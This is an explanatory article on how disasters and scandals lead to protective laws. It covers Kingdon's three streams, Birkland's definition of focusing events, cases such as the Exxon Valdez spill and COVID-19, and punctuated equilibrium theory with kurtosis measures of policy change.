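# Focusing events and scandals as causes of protective law

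## How a public problem becomes a law

Protective laws shield workers, consumers, investors or residents from harm by stronger parties, such as employers, manufacturers, company directors or polluters. Many of the best-known ones followed a disaster or a scandal. New York State rewrote its factory code in the three years after the Triangle shirtwaist fire of 1911. The US Congress tightened testing requirements for new drugs in 1962, months after most Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely abroad, had caused severe birth defects. Congress wrote new rules for company audits in 2002, less than a year after the energy trader Enron went bankrupt.

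The timing is the puzzle. Factories had burned with workers inside them before 1911, and auditors had signed misleading accounts before Enron. A harm can be familiar to inspectors, doctors and reformers for decades while the law barely moves, and then one event comes and a statute passes within months. (These are also the cases that people remember. Many fires and frauds led to no statute at all, so the famous examples are a poor guide to how often the sequence occurs.)

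### Conditions, problems and agenda items

A legislature can work on only a few things at once. A bill needs committee hearings, staff to draft it, time on the floor and usually a leader who will use bargaining power to advance it, and a budget deadline or a foreign crisis can take any of these away at short notice. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution think tank, lists limited capacity, competing demands, outside shocks and political disagreement among the barriers. Lawmakers can therefore leave a harm unaddressed without ever deciding that it is unimportant, because something else looks more urgent every week.

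In political science, the agenda is the short list of problems that lawmakers are seriously attending to at a given time. Most harms never reach it, and many are not even considered problems. Political scientists use the word "condition" for a state of affairs that people put up with. A condition becomes a problem when enough people come to believe that somebody, usually the government, ought to do something about it. This can happen without any change in the facts. A mill worker and a mill owner might both regard a crushed hand as part of the job, but the injury becomes a problem once they see it as the result of a machine that the owner could have fenced off.

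The public can then debate a problem for years without officials taking it up. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, a chapter of an American textbook, distinguishes the "systemic agenda", roughly everything the public discusses as a matter for government, from the "institutional agenda", the items that officials are actively and seriously considering. Its example of a fixture on the systemic agenda is "Medicare for All", a proposal for government-run health insurance in the United States. People argue about the proposal constantly, but that alone does not put it on the institutional agenda, which it must reach to become a statute.

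Signé describes 1997 work by Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross on "agenda denial", in which opponents of an issue deliberately keep it away from decision-makers by denying that the problem exists, discrediting the people who raise it or co-opting them. Lawmakers also choose among the issues that reach them. Signé reports a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff that compared public attention to AI on social media with the attention of the US Congress. Congress's attention to AI in general followed the public's, but only where people discussed AI's economic side. Public discussion of the ethics had no such effect, even though Congress was paying more attention to ethics over the period. The amount of public concern is therefore an unreliable predictor of what legislators will take up.

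### Kingdon's three streams

The most widely used account of how an issue becomes law comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist, in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon rejected the idea that lawmaking runs in order, with officials identifying a problem, experts drawing up options and politicians picking the best one. He built on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972), who had described organisations as "organised anarchies". According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, people in such an organisation work under ambiguity and time pressure, have unclear preferences, poorly understand how its procedures produce results, and drift in and out of decisions. Solutions circulate before anyone has a use for them, which Cohen and his co-authors described as "solutions looking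 for issues to which they might be an answer".

Kingdon carried this over to government as three streams, each with its own people and its own pace.

The problem stream contains the issues that compete for lawmakers' attention. The policy stream contains proposals. Specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and interest groups draft, criticise and recombine them, often for years, and those that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and compatible with prevailing values. The politics stream contains elections, changes of personnel, pressure from organised groups and politicians' sense of the national mood. The three streams mostly develop independently of one another.

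Signé uses invented cases, each stalled for a different reason, to show that one full stream is not enough on its own. In one, a city has traffic data, hospital records and press coverage of a surge in pedestrian deaths in its poorer districts, but no formal plan for better streets and no councillor to champion one. In another, researchers have shown that a cheap mental health screening tool works in schools, but stigma keeps people from seeing the issue as the government's responsibility. In a third, a new governor is eager to spend on rural broadband but has little idea which places lack it.

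Issues advance during policy windows, which are short periods when a law that was blocked can pass. A window may open because a problem suddenly becomes pressing or because the politics change, such as when a new administration arrives. It may close because participants feel they have dealt with the matter, because they try and fail and turn to something else, or because the event that opened it fades from attention. Careful drafting takes longer than most windows last, so the proposal that passes is often one that somebody wrote before the window opened, perhaps with another problem in mind.

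The person who connects a public problem to a proposed law is usually what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, energy and resources in a proposal and waits for the chance to pass it. Signé notes that entrepreneurs may be visible, like lobbyists and campaigners, or hidden, like analysts and academics; the ones who succeed tend to be persistent, have access to people in power and be good at building coalitions. When the chance comes, their main job is coupling, which means joining a problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment. Kingdon's example was urban mass transit in the United States, whose advocates presented roughly the same proposal first as a cure for traffic congestion, later as a remedy for pollution and later still as a way to save energy.

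Kingdon mainly explained how issues reach the agenda, but many issues that get there never become law. Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer therefore split the process in two in 2015. In Signé's summary, a problem and a policy come together in an "agenda window" to produce a proposal, and a separate "decision window" determines whether the proposal becomes law. Vetoes, party discipline and the number of votes matter far more at the second stage. Camilla Bakken Øvald revised this model in 2024, arguing that the first stage often produces only a commitment to act, whose content is still open to bargaining. Her revision fits the familiar case of a government that promises a law immediately after a disaster and then takes a year to work out what it will contain.

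The model's popularity is not much evidence of how much it explains. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on his framework, but only 334 of them, about one in ten, set out to apply it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions. This matters most for the policy window. If the only sign of an open window is that a law passed, the claim that laws pass through open windows is true by definition. Later scholars have tried to fix this with conditions that one can check before the vote, including a sudden change in a statistic, an acceptable cost and limited organised opposition. Others have specified which actors belong to each stream. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, assign communities of experts to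 the problem stream, groups attached to a particular policy tool to the policy stream, and advocacy coalitions to the politics stream.

Another gap is that Kingdon wrote much about how policies change but less about why so many stay the same for decades. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made that stability central to their theory of punctuated equilibrium. The three streams are still useful for working out what had to be in place before a given law could pass, and most later work on disasters and reform uses them.

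### How a problem gets noticed

Kingdon named three ways in which a problem comes to the attention of people in government.

One is an indicator, a statistic that tracks a problem over time, such as deaths per year. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* uses the example of opioid addiction. In the early 2000s, American doctors began to report more deaths from it, and policymakers paid more attention as the figures changed. The same text adds that officials often ignore such changes or judge them too small to act on. Someone has to collect the data, and someone with a reason to publicize it has to do so, typically an interest group, an agency or a policy entrepreneur with a proposal to advance. Even when an indicator changes sharply, the pressure to act is weakened because there is no particular day on which doing nothing becomes embarrassing.

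Officials also learn from feedback on what the government already does. Teaching material on public policy from the Queensland University of Technology lists performance monitoring, research, casework and correspondence as sources of this feedback. Some of it arrives formally, through reports and inquiries, and some through press stories and conversations. Feedback often exposes a programme that wastes money or a rule that doesn't work as intended. It is much less likely to expose a harm that no programme covers, because there is no file to review and no official whose job is to read the complaints. New protective laws often have to address such harms.

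The third way is a focusing event, a sudden, rare and harmful event that pushes a problem onto the agenda. *During Disaster* (2021), an article on the concept, quotes Kingdon's view that problems "need a little push" before people in and around government notice them, and that a crisis or disaster can supply it. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, such an event can reveal present and future harms, mobilise people against the policy failures behind them, and create an opening for debate and change. Focusing events often work together with slower signals, because data that officials had filed away gets new attention when reporters ask whether anyone saw the catastrophe coming.

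Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who did most to make focusing events measurable, found that they do not always open a policy window. In Signé's account of his work, the outcome depends on how clear the causes and harms are, whether the public already cares about the field, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

### Disasters, accidents and scandals

The events that do this work come in different kinds, and the words for them overlap in everyday use.

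An accident is an unintended failure in something that people built or operate. In December 1967 the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed during the evening rush hour and killed 46 people. The next year, Congress called for national standards of bridge inspection. A disaster is harm on a scale that overwhelms the place it strikes, whatever the cause. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. In 1958 the Dutch parliament passed the Delta Act, the legal basis for a large system of sea defences.

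A scandal is the public revelation of conduct, often concealed, that breaks a shared norm. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed the course of syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them what they had. An Associated Press report in July 1972 turned the study into a scandal, and in 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act to protect people who take part in research.

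The public usually hears of a bridge collapse or a flood on the day it does its damage, but a scandal can break long after the harm began. The Tuskegee study became a scandal when it was exposed to the public in 1972, forty years after it started, although its doctors had been publishing results in medical journals for most of that time. A scandal therefore needs someone to expose the harm, such as a journalist, a prosecutor or an employee with a conscience, and without that person the harm can continue. Scandals also tend to have an identifiable culprit, whereas after a flood people may argue for years over whether anyone was to blame. An accident can also become a scandal, for example if investigators find that a bridge's owners knew of a crack and hid it.

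### From harm to statute

The full process begins with a harm, which may continue for years while most people treat it as a condition rather than a problem to solve. An event then ties the harm to a date, a place and usually some names. The press takes notice, followed by politicians. People then assign blame, and their choice of culprit narrows the choice of remedy. A fire blamed on a careless foreman calls for a prosecution, while one blamed on a law that never required a second exit calls for a new law. Somebody has to put forward a proposal, which in Kingdon's model may well be older than the event, and legislators have to pass it as a statute before the window of opportunity closes.

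Enforcement comes next, and it depends on inspectors, budgets and courts. Signé points out that even an adopted policy can fall well short of its aims. Lawmakers can also retreat, because the firms that bear the cost of a new rule still care about it after the public has turned to something else, and they can ask for exemptions, longer deadlines or repeal.

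## What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three different things: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive imaging machine that came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. Unlike an earthquake, a symbol has no specific date or place, so its effect on lawmakers is hard to measure. Thomas Birkland limited the term to crises and disasters. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

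His definition, which *During Disaster* quotes in full, has five parts. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or suggests that harm is coming. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one area or "community of interest", meaning people with a shared stake. Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

### The five parts of the definition

A sudden event gives nobody time to prepare. Groups that benefit from existing policy usually try to keep a dispute small, and surprise makes this harder. Surprise also makes many people realise at about the same time that a problem exists, which Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery" in 1972. The H5N1 bird flu of 2005 did not meet the test of suddenness, because experts could see a possible pandemic coming and governments had time to plan for one. A protest march does not meet it either, since the organisers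 pick the date.

Rarity matters because specialists learn little from the tenth accident of the same kind, and reporters have less to say about it. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, suggests that events may stop working as focusing events if they become frequent enough. An oil spill in a heavily industrial area, for instance, may look like more damage to an already damaged place. But focusing events need only be relatively rare. Two close together can have more effect than one, because they are harder to dismiss as a fluke. In Kingdon's interviews with transport specialists, every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the following year.

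Harm gives reformers evidence that a policy has failed. They can argue that their proposal would have prevented the event or made it less damaging, and pictures of the victims help them make that case. A scientific breakthrough may be just as sudden and rare, but it does not meet the definition because it is not harmful. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a borderline case. Part of the reactor's fuel melted, but the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. It qualifies only as a sign that a worse accident could happen, and the nuclear industry disputed even that, arguing that the backup systems had worked.

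Plane crashes change safety rules more readily than car crashes do because their deaths are concentrated. Flying is safer than driving, but an airliner crash kills many people in one place at once, while road deaths occur a few at a time all over the country. Road deaths as a whole are therefore too dispersed to be a focusing event, however high the total.

When everyone hears the news at once, insiders have no head start to agree on an explanation or play the matter down. Many scandals do not meet this part of Birkland's definition. Health officials knew of the Tuskegee study for decades before the public did. The definition still fits if we treat the 1972 newspaper report as the event, which seems reasonable, but the need to do so shows that Birkland designed it for disasters and that it must be stretched somewhat to cover concealed wrongdoing.

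### Why Birkland calls the events "potential"

An event can have all five features and still not change the agenda. Birkland calls his theory "retrodictive" because an analyst can only tell how much an event focused attention by looking back at what followed. He has generally looked for effects in the two years after an event, although he accepts that some fade much faster and others last longer. The word "potential" in "potential focusing event" keeps the theory from being circular, because an observer can check for the five features within days, before anyone knows what Congress will do. The claim that such events change the agenda can therefore turn out to be wrong.

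Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States in September 2024. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026), the storm changed neither people's views on climate change nor their intentions to vote for politicians who favoured stricter climate policies. Lawmakers could still have taken up flood warnings or building standards in response, even though voters' views on climate had not changed.

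More harm need not lead to more reform. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing Disasters?*, built a mathematical model in which a climate disaster has two opposing effects. It makes people see more value in cutting emissions, but it also destroys output and leaves the government to pay for reconstruction. Under some conditions, more extreme disasters in the model are less likely to lead to policies that cut emissions. The result is theoretical, but it is a good reason to doubt that anyone can predict what a legislature will do from the death toll alone.

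### Measuring how much an event focuses attention

In *After Disaster*, Birkland measured how the size of the agenda changed around each event and tried to explain statistically why some disasters attract more official attention than others. His lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), list the explanatory variables: media coverage, deaths and damage, the number of people the event might reasonably affect, the number of participants in the discussion, and the tone of their comments on existing policy.

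The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, and tone mattered more for earthquakes. Birkland attributes the difference to "more politics" in earthquakes, since a large community of seismologists and structural engineers has pressed for better policy for decades. He calls natural disaster policy in general a "policy without publics". Few ordinary citizens campaign about building codes, so progress depends on experts who keep proposals under discussion between disasters.

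Testimony to Congress fits this account. Witnesses at hurricane hearings mainly discussed disaster relief, whether or not they mentioned a particular storm. Witnesses at earthquake hearings also focused on relief when they mentioned a particular earthquake, but when they mentioned none, they mainly discussed the national programme to reduce earthquake hazards. The earthquake specialists therefore had something to ask Congress for even when there had been no recent earthquake.

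The laws on earthquakes and hurricanes differ as well. California passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings, after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, it passed laws on hospital safety and on building near faults. Birkland also links two Californian laws of 1986 to the Mexico City earthquake of 1985. Congress created the national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create an equivalent for wind damage until 2004, twelve years after Hurricane Andrew exposed shoddy construction and weak enforcement of building codes in Florida. Birkland thought Andrew was the only hurricane that had influenced state policy as much as the major earthquakes had.

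The organised community probably made a difference, but this comparison can't show how much. Birkland lists other contrasts between earthquakes and hurricanes, any of which could explain part of the gap. Earthquakes strike without warning and so inspire more dread, while people can prepare for a hurricane or leave. Several large earthquakes have hit the same state, whereas major hurricanes are fewer and more scattered. Protection against earthquakes relies on engineering, while protection against hurricanes relies more on limits to land use, which are generally unpopular.

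In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied what organised groups do after disasters and industrial accidents. Most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Groups often tried to widen the argument or contain it, depending on whether they wanted change.

### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over oil spill clean-up legislation when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. In 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed policy on preventing and responding to spills. The spill had every feature in Birkland's definition. It was sudden, it was unlike the routine spills of an industrial harbour, and it obviously damaged one stretch of coast. Television carried pictures of oiled birds and blackened beaches to the rest of the country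 almost immediately. Birkland doubts that the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not have spread the images so easily.

In congressional hearings after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups testified more often than before and referred to specific spills by name. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the *Exxon Valdez*. The nuclear industry had been much more willing to testify to Congress about the Three Mile Island accident, because with no visible damage it could present the episode as a success for its safety systems. Opinion on nuclear power had also polarised well before the accident in 1979, and the accident had less concrete results.

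The spill strongly supports Birkland's theory, but it also exposes a gap in the definition. A spill of the same size in an industrial port could have been just as sudden, harmful and well publicised. Birkland thinks the Alaskan setting made a large difference because Americans thought of the place as pristine wilderness. None of the definition's five parts measures what a place means to people who have never been there, so the definition is much better at identifying possible focusing events than at ranking them.

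### What comes into focus

Despite its name, a focusing event doesn't always make a problem clearer. It draws more attention to the problem, but that doesn't always bring new information, and people may still disagree when it does. In his earlier work, Birkland assumed that a disaster supplies information about causes, so that the debate narrows to a few explanations and policymakers learn what went wrong. By 2019 he considered this view too "mechanistic".

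The attacks of 11 September 2001 are his main example. The hijackers got weapons past airport screening and broke into cockpits through doors that did not lock. Congress addressed both problems, but advocates also used the attacks to promote better bomb detection, tighter controls on airport workers and many other measures that the industry had discussed for years. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, more than a year before the official commission on the attacks existed. Politicians who favoured stronger criminal law had long wanted many of its provisions.

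People also offered many explanations for the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, including easy access to guns, violent entertainment and lax parenting. The federal laws that followed mainly increased penalties and funded school security. Congress had few other options that were both constitutional and politically feasible, since it does not run schools, cannot easily restrict films or games, and faced a powerful gun lobby. Birkland concludes that an event first increases the number of ideas under discussion, and that cost, law and politics then eliminate most of them.

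He also objects that other researchers use the term too freely, often without asking whether their case fits. He wants to reserve it for sudden, harmful and unexpected events and to drop the symbols and personal experiences that Kingdon included. He also complains that scholars tend to study disaster-prone fields, which may mean they pick the cases where events are most likely to have mattered.

### COVID-19 and the limits of the definition

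The COVID-19 pandemic soon became the most common example of the term being used loosely. Journalists and academics called it a focusing event for health care, schools, housing and immigration. In *During Disaster*, Rob DeLeo, Kristin Taylor, Deserai Crow and Birkland himself compared the pandemic with the definition and found that it matched surprisingly little of it.

They accepted that the COVID-19 pandemic was relatively rare and plainly harmful, but not that it was sudden, because the United States had weeks of warning between the reports from Wuhan in December 2019 and the first known spread within American communities in late February. Because the pandemic was global, it also did not meet the requirement that harm be concentrated. They also judged that officials knew before the public did. Their evidence for this is mixed, because the *New York Times* reported the outbreak on 6 January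 2020, a day before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its incident management structure. The better argument is that widespread coverage began only in February and March, when officials had already been following the virus for weeks.

To measure attention, the team counted references to COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, bird flu and swine flu in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, the record of what members say in Congress. The counts covered 103 quarters, from the start of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. The team used a regression to relate them to the number of human cases of each disease worldwide. For COVID-19, the coefficient in the *Congressional Record* was 0.706, which the team interpreted as almost 70 per cent more references for each standard deviation increase in cases (about 1.7 million).

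That reading is almost certainly wrong. The team used a negative binomial model, which normally predicts the logarithm of a count, so the effect is the exponential of the coefficient. The team had rescaled every predictor to average zero, so in a model of the raw counts the intercept would equal the average, 40.3 entries a quarter. The reported intercept is 3.238, which makes sense only as a logarithm (its exponential is about 25 entries). The exponential of 0.706 is 2.03, so each standard deviation increase in cases went with about twice as many entries.

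For the *New York Times* the coefficient was 3.394, which the team reported as an increase of more than 300 per cent. Correctly converted, it means nearly 30 times as many stories for each standard deviation. This can't hold as a general rule, because two standard deviations would multiply coverage by almost 900, from a baseline of about 55 stories a quarter to nearly 49,000. The estimate probably mostly reflects how unusual 2020 was, since COVID-19 existed in only the last three quarters of the data. The pandemic clearly dominated both agendas, but the regression doesn't reliably show how attention rises with each additional case.

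Attention to COVID-19 led Congress to pass eleven laws on it between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. Congress also corrected a loan programme after small businesses complained about its terms. But these laws paid for testing, treatment and economic support during the emergency, and none restructured public health to prevent another pandemic. An event can therefore dominate the agenda and lead to many laws without creating much lasting protection.

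The team responded by treating indicators and focusing events as two ends of a continuum. Their typology sorts events by how fast cases or other signs of harm accumulate and by how long the effects last.

| | Signs of harm build gradually, over many months or years | Signs of harm build rapidly, over weeks or a few months |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects last up to a couple of months** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention from US policymakers | Most natural disasters, and SARS in 2003: a burst of attention that soon fades, with limited learning |
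| **Effects last from several months to over a year** | Bird flu: time to prepare before a crisis | COVID-19: several policy windows, but mostly relief during the emergency |

The regression partly supports the bird flu entry. A rise of about eight human cases worldwide was associated with roughly 37 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record* (after the same conversion) but had no statistically significant effect on coverage in the *New York Times*. Congress apparently paid attention to a slow threat that barely changed the newspaper's coverage. However, the typology has no firm thresholds, and a disease can change category quickly. The team also warn that neither speed nor duration is enough to cause reform, because policymakers still have to choose to act.

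### Whether disasters still attract as much attention

A 2026 article, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, argues that the pandemic weakened the effect of later disasters. It compares Google searches over a one-year period for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Searches were significantly lower both during and after the pandemic. The article argues that the flood of information and misinformation that came with COVID-19, together with political polarisation, made people less responsive to disasters and to the stories campaigners tell about them.

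The drop may be real, but its cause is harder to establish. Six storms per period is a small sample, and stronger storms attract far more attention than weaker ones even when they do similar damage, so the result depends heavily on how well the three groups of storms match. People may also have moved from search engines to other sources of news. Searches measure the public's interest, while Congress has its own reasons to discuss hurricanes, especially the relief money that states request after each one.

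## Why policy stands still and then changes abruptly

The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress, so a full account of the Oil Pollution Act has to explain the deadlock and how the spill ended it. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, tries to explain both stability and sudden change in policy. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, takes its name from evolutionary biology, where the term describes species that change little for long periods and then change quickly. In policy, a punctuation is a large, abrupt change after a long period of small ones.

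Industries that had looked unbeatable for decades sometimes lost their protection within a few years. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) called it misleading to say that American politics tended towards balance. Many political scientists of the time held this view because they thought any group that pushed for change provoked another to push back. Baumgartner and Jones planned to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking, car safety and child abuse, using press coverage, congressional records, lists of interest groups and data on regulation.

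### How a policy monopoly holds and breaks

A policy monopoly is a closed group that controls both how people understand an issue and who decides on it. Its members are typically officials in an agency, legislators on the relevant committee and representatives of the affected industry. Cairney (2011) explains in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* that a monopoly needs an institution that limits who can take part and a powerful idea that justifies the arrangement. Baumgartner and Jones called this idea a policy image. For example, Americans first associated pesticides with the end of malaria and later with cancer.

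Members of a policy monopoly keep others away mainly by making the issue look dull. They may present the problem as solved, with only administration left, or as too technical for outsiders. They also settle disputes among themselves, because public complaints attract newcomers who reduce the members' influence. This doesn't require a conspiracy, because senior politicians can follow only a few issues and leave the rest to officials, who depend on specialist groups for information. As Cairney points out, this is true whichever party governs, so most policies survive a change of government.

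Excluded groups can try to persuade the insiders, or they can go to another venue, meaning an institution with authority to decide the issue. A group that an agency ignores might try a court, a state government or a different congressional committee. Political scientists call this venue shopping. It can work because institutions may accept different images of the same issue at the same time. An agriculture committee might regard a pesticide as a farm tool while a health committee regards it as a poison.

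While a monopoly is intact, feedback is negative, meaning pressure for change meets resistance and policy stays roughly where it was. Once the monopoly weakens, feedback can become positive. A new image of the issue attracts people who had ignored it, and they take the issue to a new venue. Hearings or lawsuits there produce news coverage, which spreads the new image and draws in more venues. Each step makes the next easier, so change accelerates. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014), a conference paper, describes the result as a surge of self-reinforcing changes that quickly produces a new equilibrium.

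The same feedback can also build a monopoly. Baumgartner and Jones distinguished a "wave of enthusiasm" from a "wave of criticism". An example of enthusiasm is the 1957 fire ant campaign, in which officials at the Department of Agriculture convinced others that they could eradicate the ant, and the government sprayed pesticide from the air over almost the entire South. Enthusiasm of this kind creates institutions that promote a technology. Protective laws are more likely to come from a wave of criticism, often decades later, when those institutions obstruct reform.

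### The case of American nuclear power

Baumgartner and Jones used civilian nuclear power as their main example of how a policy monopoly is built and then collapses. They wrote that in 1955 Americans were convinced the atom would generate electricity "too cheap to meter", and that two decades later the public was just as convinced that nuclear power was dangerous, risky and "somehow devious".

The institutions of the 1950s suited the earlier image. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 charged the Atomic Energy Commission with continuing the weapons programme, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The same agency therefore promoted and policed the industry. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy dominated the programme from 1947 until the mid-1970s. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists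 (1982) describes a symbiotic relationship between the committee and the Commission, in which many basic decisions were made behind closed doors and then announced. According to the trade publication Power Magazine, the committee also gained influence over funding in 1951, when the Senate, but not the House, gave three of its members seats on the appropriations committee for all atomic matters.

This arrangement broke down in the 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission was the main federal body for nuclear safety until 1975, according to a history that the NRC (1997) reprinted. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, describe how influence passed from professionals to activists, concerned citizens and above all the mass media, while most scientific experts continued to support nuclear energy.

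The accident at Three Mile Island came in 1979, after much of this had happened. The building programme had stalled well before then, as Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* points out, so the accident did not start the industry's decline, even though utilities ordered no new plants in the years that followed. But it did change public opinion. In a poll taken just before the accident, 53 per cent of respondents approved of more nuclear plants and 29 per cent opposed them. Afterwards, opponents became a majority for the first time.

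That poll is also hard to reconcile with Baumgartner and Jones's claim that Americans were firmly convinced of the dangers by about 1975. The monopoly seems to have collapsed while most people with an opinion still supported new plants. If so, the image that mattered was probably the one held by journalists, campaigners and officials in rival venues, and a monopoly can lose control of an issue before it loses public support.

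### Friction and accumulating pressure

Some policies stand still even when no closed group protects them. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, offered a more general explanation based on friction, the effort of noticing, agreeing and legislating that keeps policy still until pressure overcomes it. *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) divides friction into two kinds. Cognitive friction comes from limited attention, which leads governments to focus too much on a few problems and neglect most others. Institutional friction comes from the rules for making decisions, such as the requirement that both houses of Congress pass the same bill.

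The American pension system shows how long friction can hold back a popular reform. Congress amended Social Security in 1939 and then made only two very minor adjustments before 1950. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) describes how Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged change, advisory commissions recommended it and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would have raised money in the short run, since new contributors would pay in for years before they retired. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77 per cent and greatly widened coverage. Real spending on the programme, which had grown by 3 per cent in the previous fiscal year, grew by 25 per cent in the next and by 37 per cent in the year after that.

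The usual analogy for abrupt policy change is an earthquake. Two of the earth's plates press against each other, and friction holds them in place while strain builds, until they slip all at once. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, stress that a violent earthquake results from friction and the built-up strain, and does not require a sudden increase in the force on the plates. They expect governments to behave similarly, responding too little for years and then too much as they catch up.

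### The statistical signature

If the friction model is right, a record of yearly policy changes should contain a great many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and relatively few in between. Researchers test for this with kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. To calculate it, they take each value's distance from the average, raise it to the fourth power and average the results. They then divide by the square of the variance:

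$$k = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is one year's change, $\mu$ is the average change and $n$ is the number of years. The fourth power gives very large changes much more weight than small ones. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

An invented example shows how friction raises kurtosis. Suppose that pressure for a new law grows by 1 unit a year, and that the law changes only when 10 units have accumulated, then moves by the full 10. Over ten years, the yearly changes are nine zeros and one ten. Their average is 1 and their variance is 9. The average fourth power of their deviations from the mean is (9 × 1 + 6,561) / 10 = 657, so the kurtosis is 657 / 81, or about 8.1. With a threshold of 20 units, a full cycle has nineteen zeros and one twenty, and the kurtosis rises to about 18. Pressure grows steadily in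 both cases, so the abruptness comes entirely from the threshold.

Now suppose a disaster adds 4 units of pressure. If it happens in year 6, pressure jumps from 6 to 10 and the law changes. If it happens in year 1, pressure reaches only 5 and the law doesn't change yet. If public anger then fades before pressure reaches 10, the law changes in year 10, as it would have without the disaster. If the added pressure lasts, the law changes in year 6, even though no disaster happens that year.

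### When an event sets only the date

In the example, the disaster in year 6 supplied 4 of the 10 units and brought the reform forward by four years. The law would have passed anyway, though people who lived through the disaster would probably say it caused the law. Where pressure accumulates like this, an event often explains when a reform happens more than why. Two equally terrible accidents can then have very different results because one happened before enough pressure had built up.

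The response can also be larger than the shock that triggers it. In the example, the law moves by 10 units after a shock of 4 because the change also deals with everything that had built up before. Real statutes passed after a disaster often include measures that have little to do with it, as the security laws after 11 September 2001 did. Some of this is opportunism, but a legislature that has postponed reform of a whole field for years also has other complaints to address.

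The argument assumes that the pressure was still growing. If it had stopped at 6 units, the law would never have changed without the disaster, which would then be as much a cause of the reform as anything else. An event can also affect which remedy legislators choose, which the example leaves out because its law can move in only one direction. The long deadlock over oil spills suggests that a lot of pressure had built up before 1989, but it doesn't show whether Congress would have acted by, say, 1995 without the *Exxon Valdez*.

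### Measured values

Jones and colleagues tested the friction model on 305,486 observations from the United States. They expected kurtosis to rise with the difficulty of reaching a decision. Markets, elections and news coverage should have the lowest values because few people have to agree before anything changes. Values should be higher for congressional hearings, which require more organisation, and higher again for statutes, which need the cooperation of both houses and the president. Budgets should have the highest values because they come at the end of the process and follow entrenched routines.

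Average kurtosis rose as expected, from about 6.4 for elections, news coverage and the stock market to 22.8 for hearings, statutes and other parts of the policy process, and 72.4 for budgets. But some individual results didn't fit the pattern. Statutes scored 23.8, lower than hearings in either house, although passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. Presidential executive orders scored 9.8, slightly below coverage in the *New York Times*.

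Ordinary kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values, so Baumgartner and colleagues excluded changes of more than 1,000 per cent and also used L-kurtosis, a more stable version that equals about 0.123 for a normal distribution. They calculated it for 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. The table shows simple averages of their published L-kurtosis values for each stage, next to the earlier American figures for ordinary kurtosis.

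| | Kurtosis, US | L-kurtosis, US | L-kurtosis, Denmark | L-kurtosis, Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal distribution** | 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Inputs, such as elections and news** | 6.4 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| **Policy processes, such as hearings and laws** | 22.8 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| **Budgets** | 72.4 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

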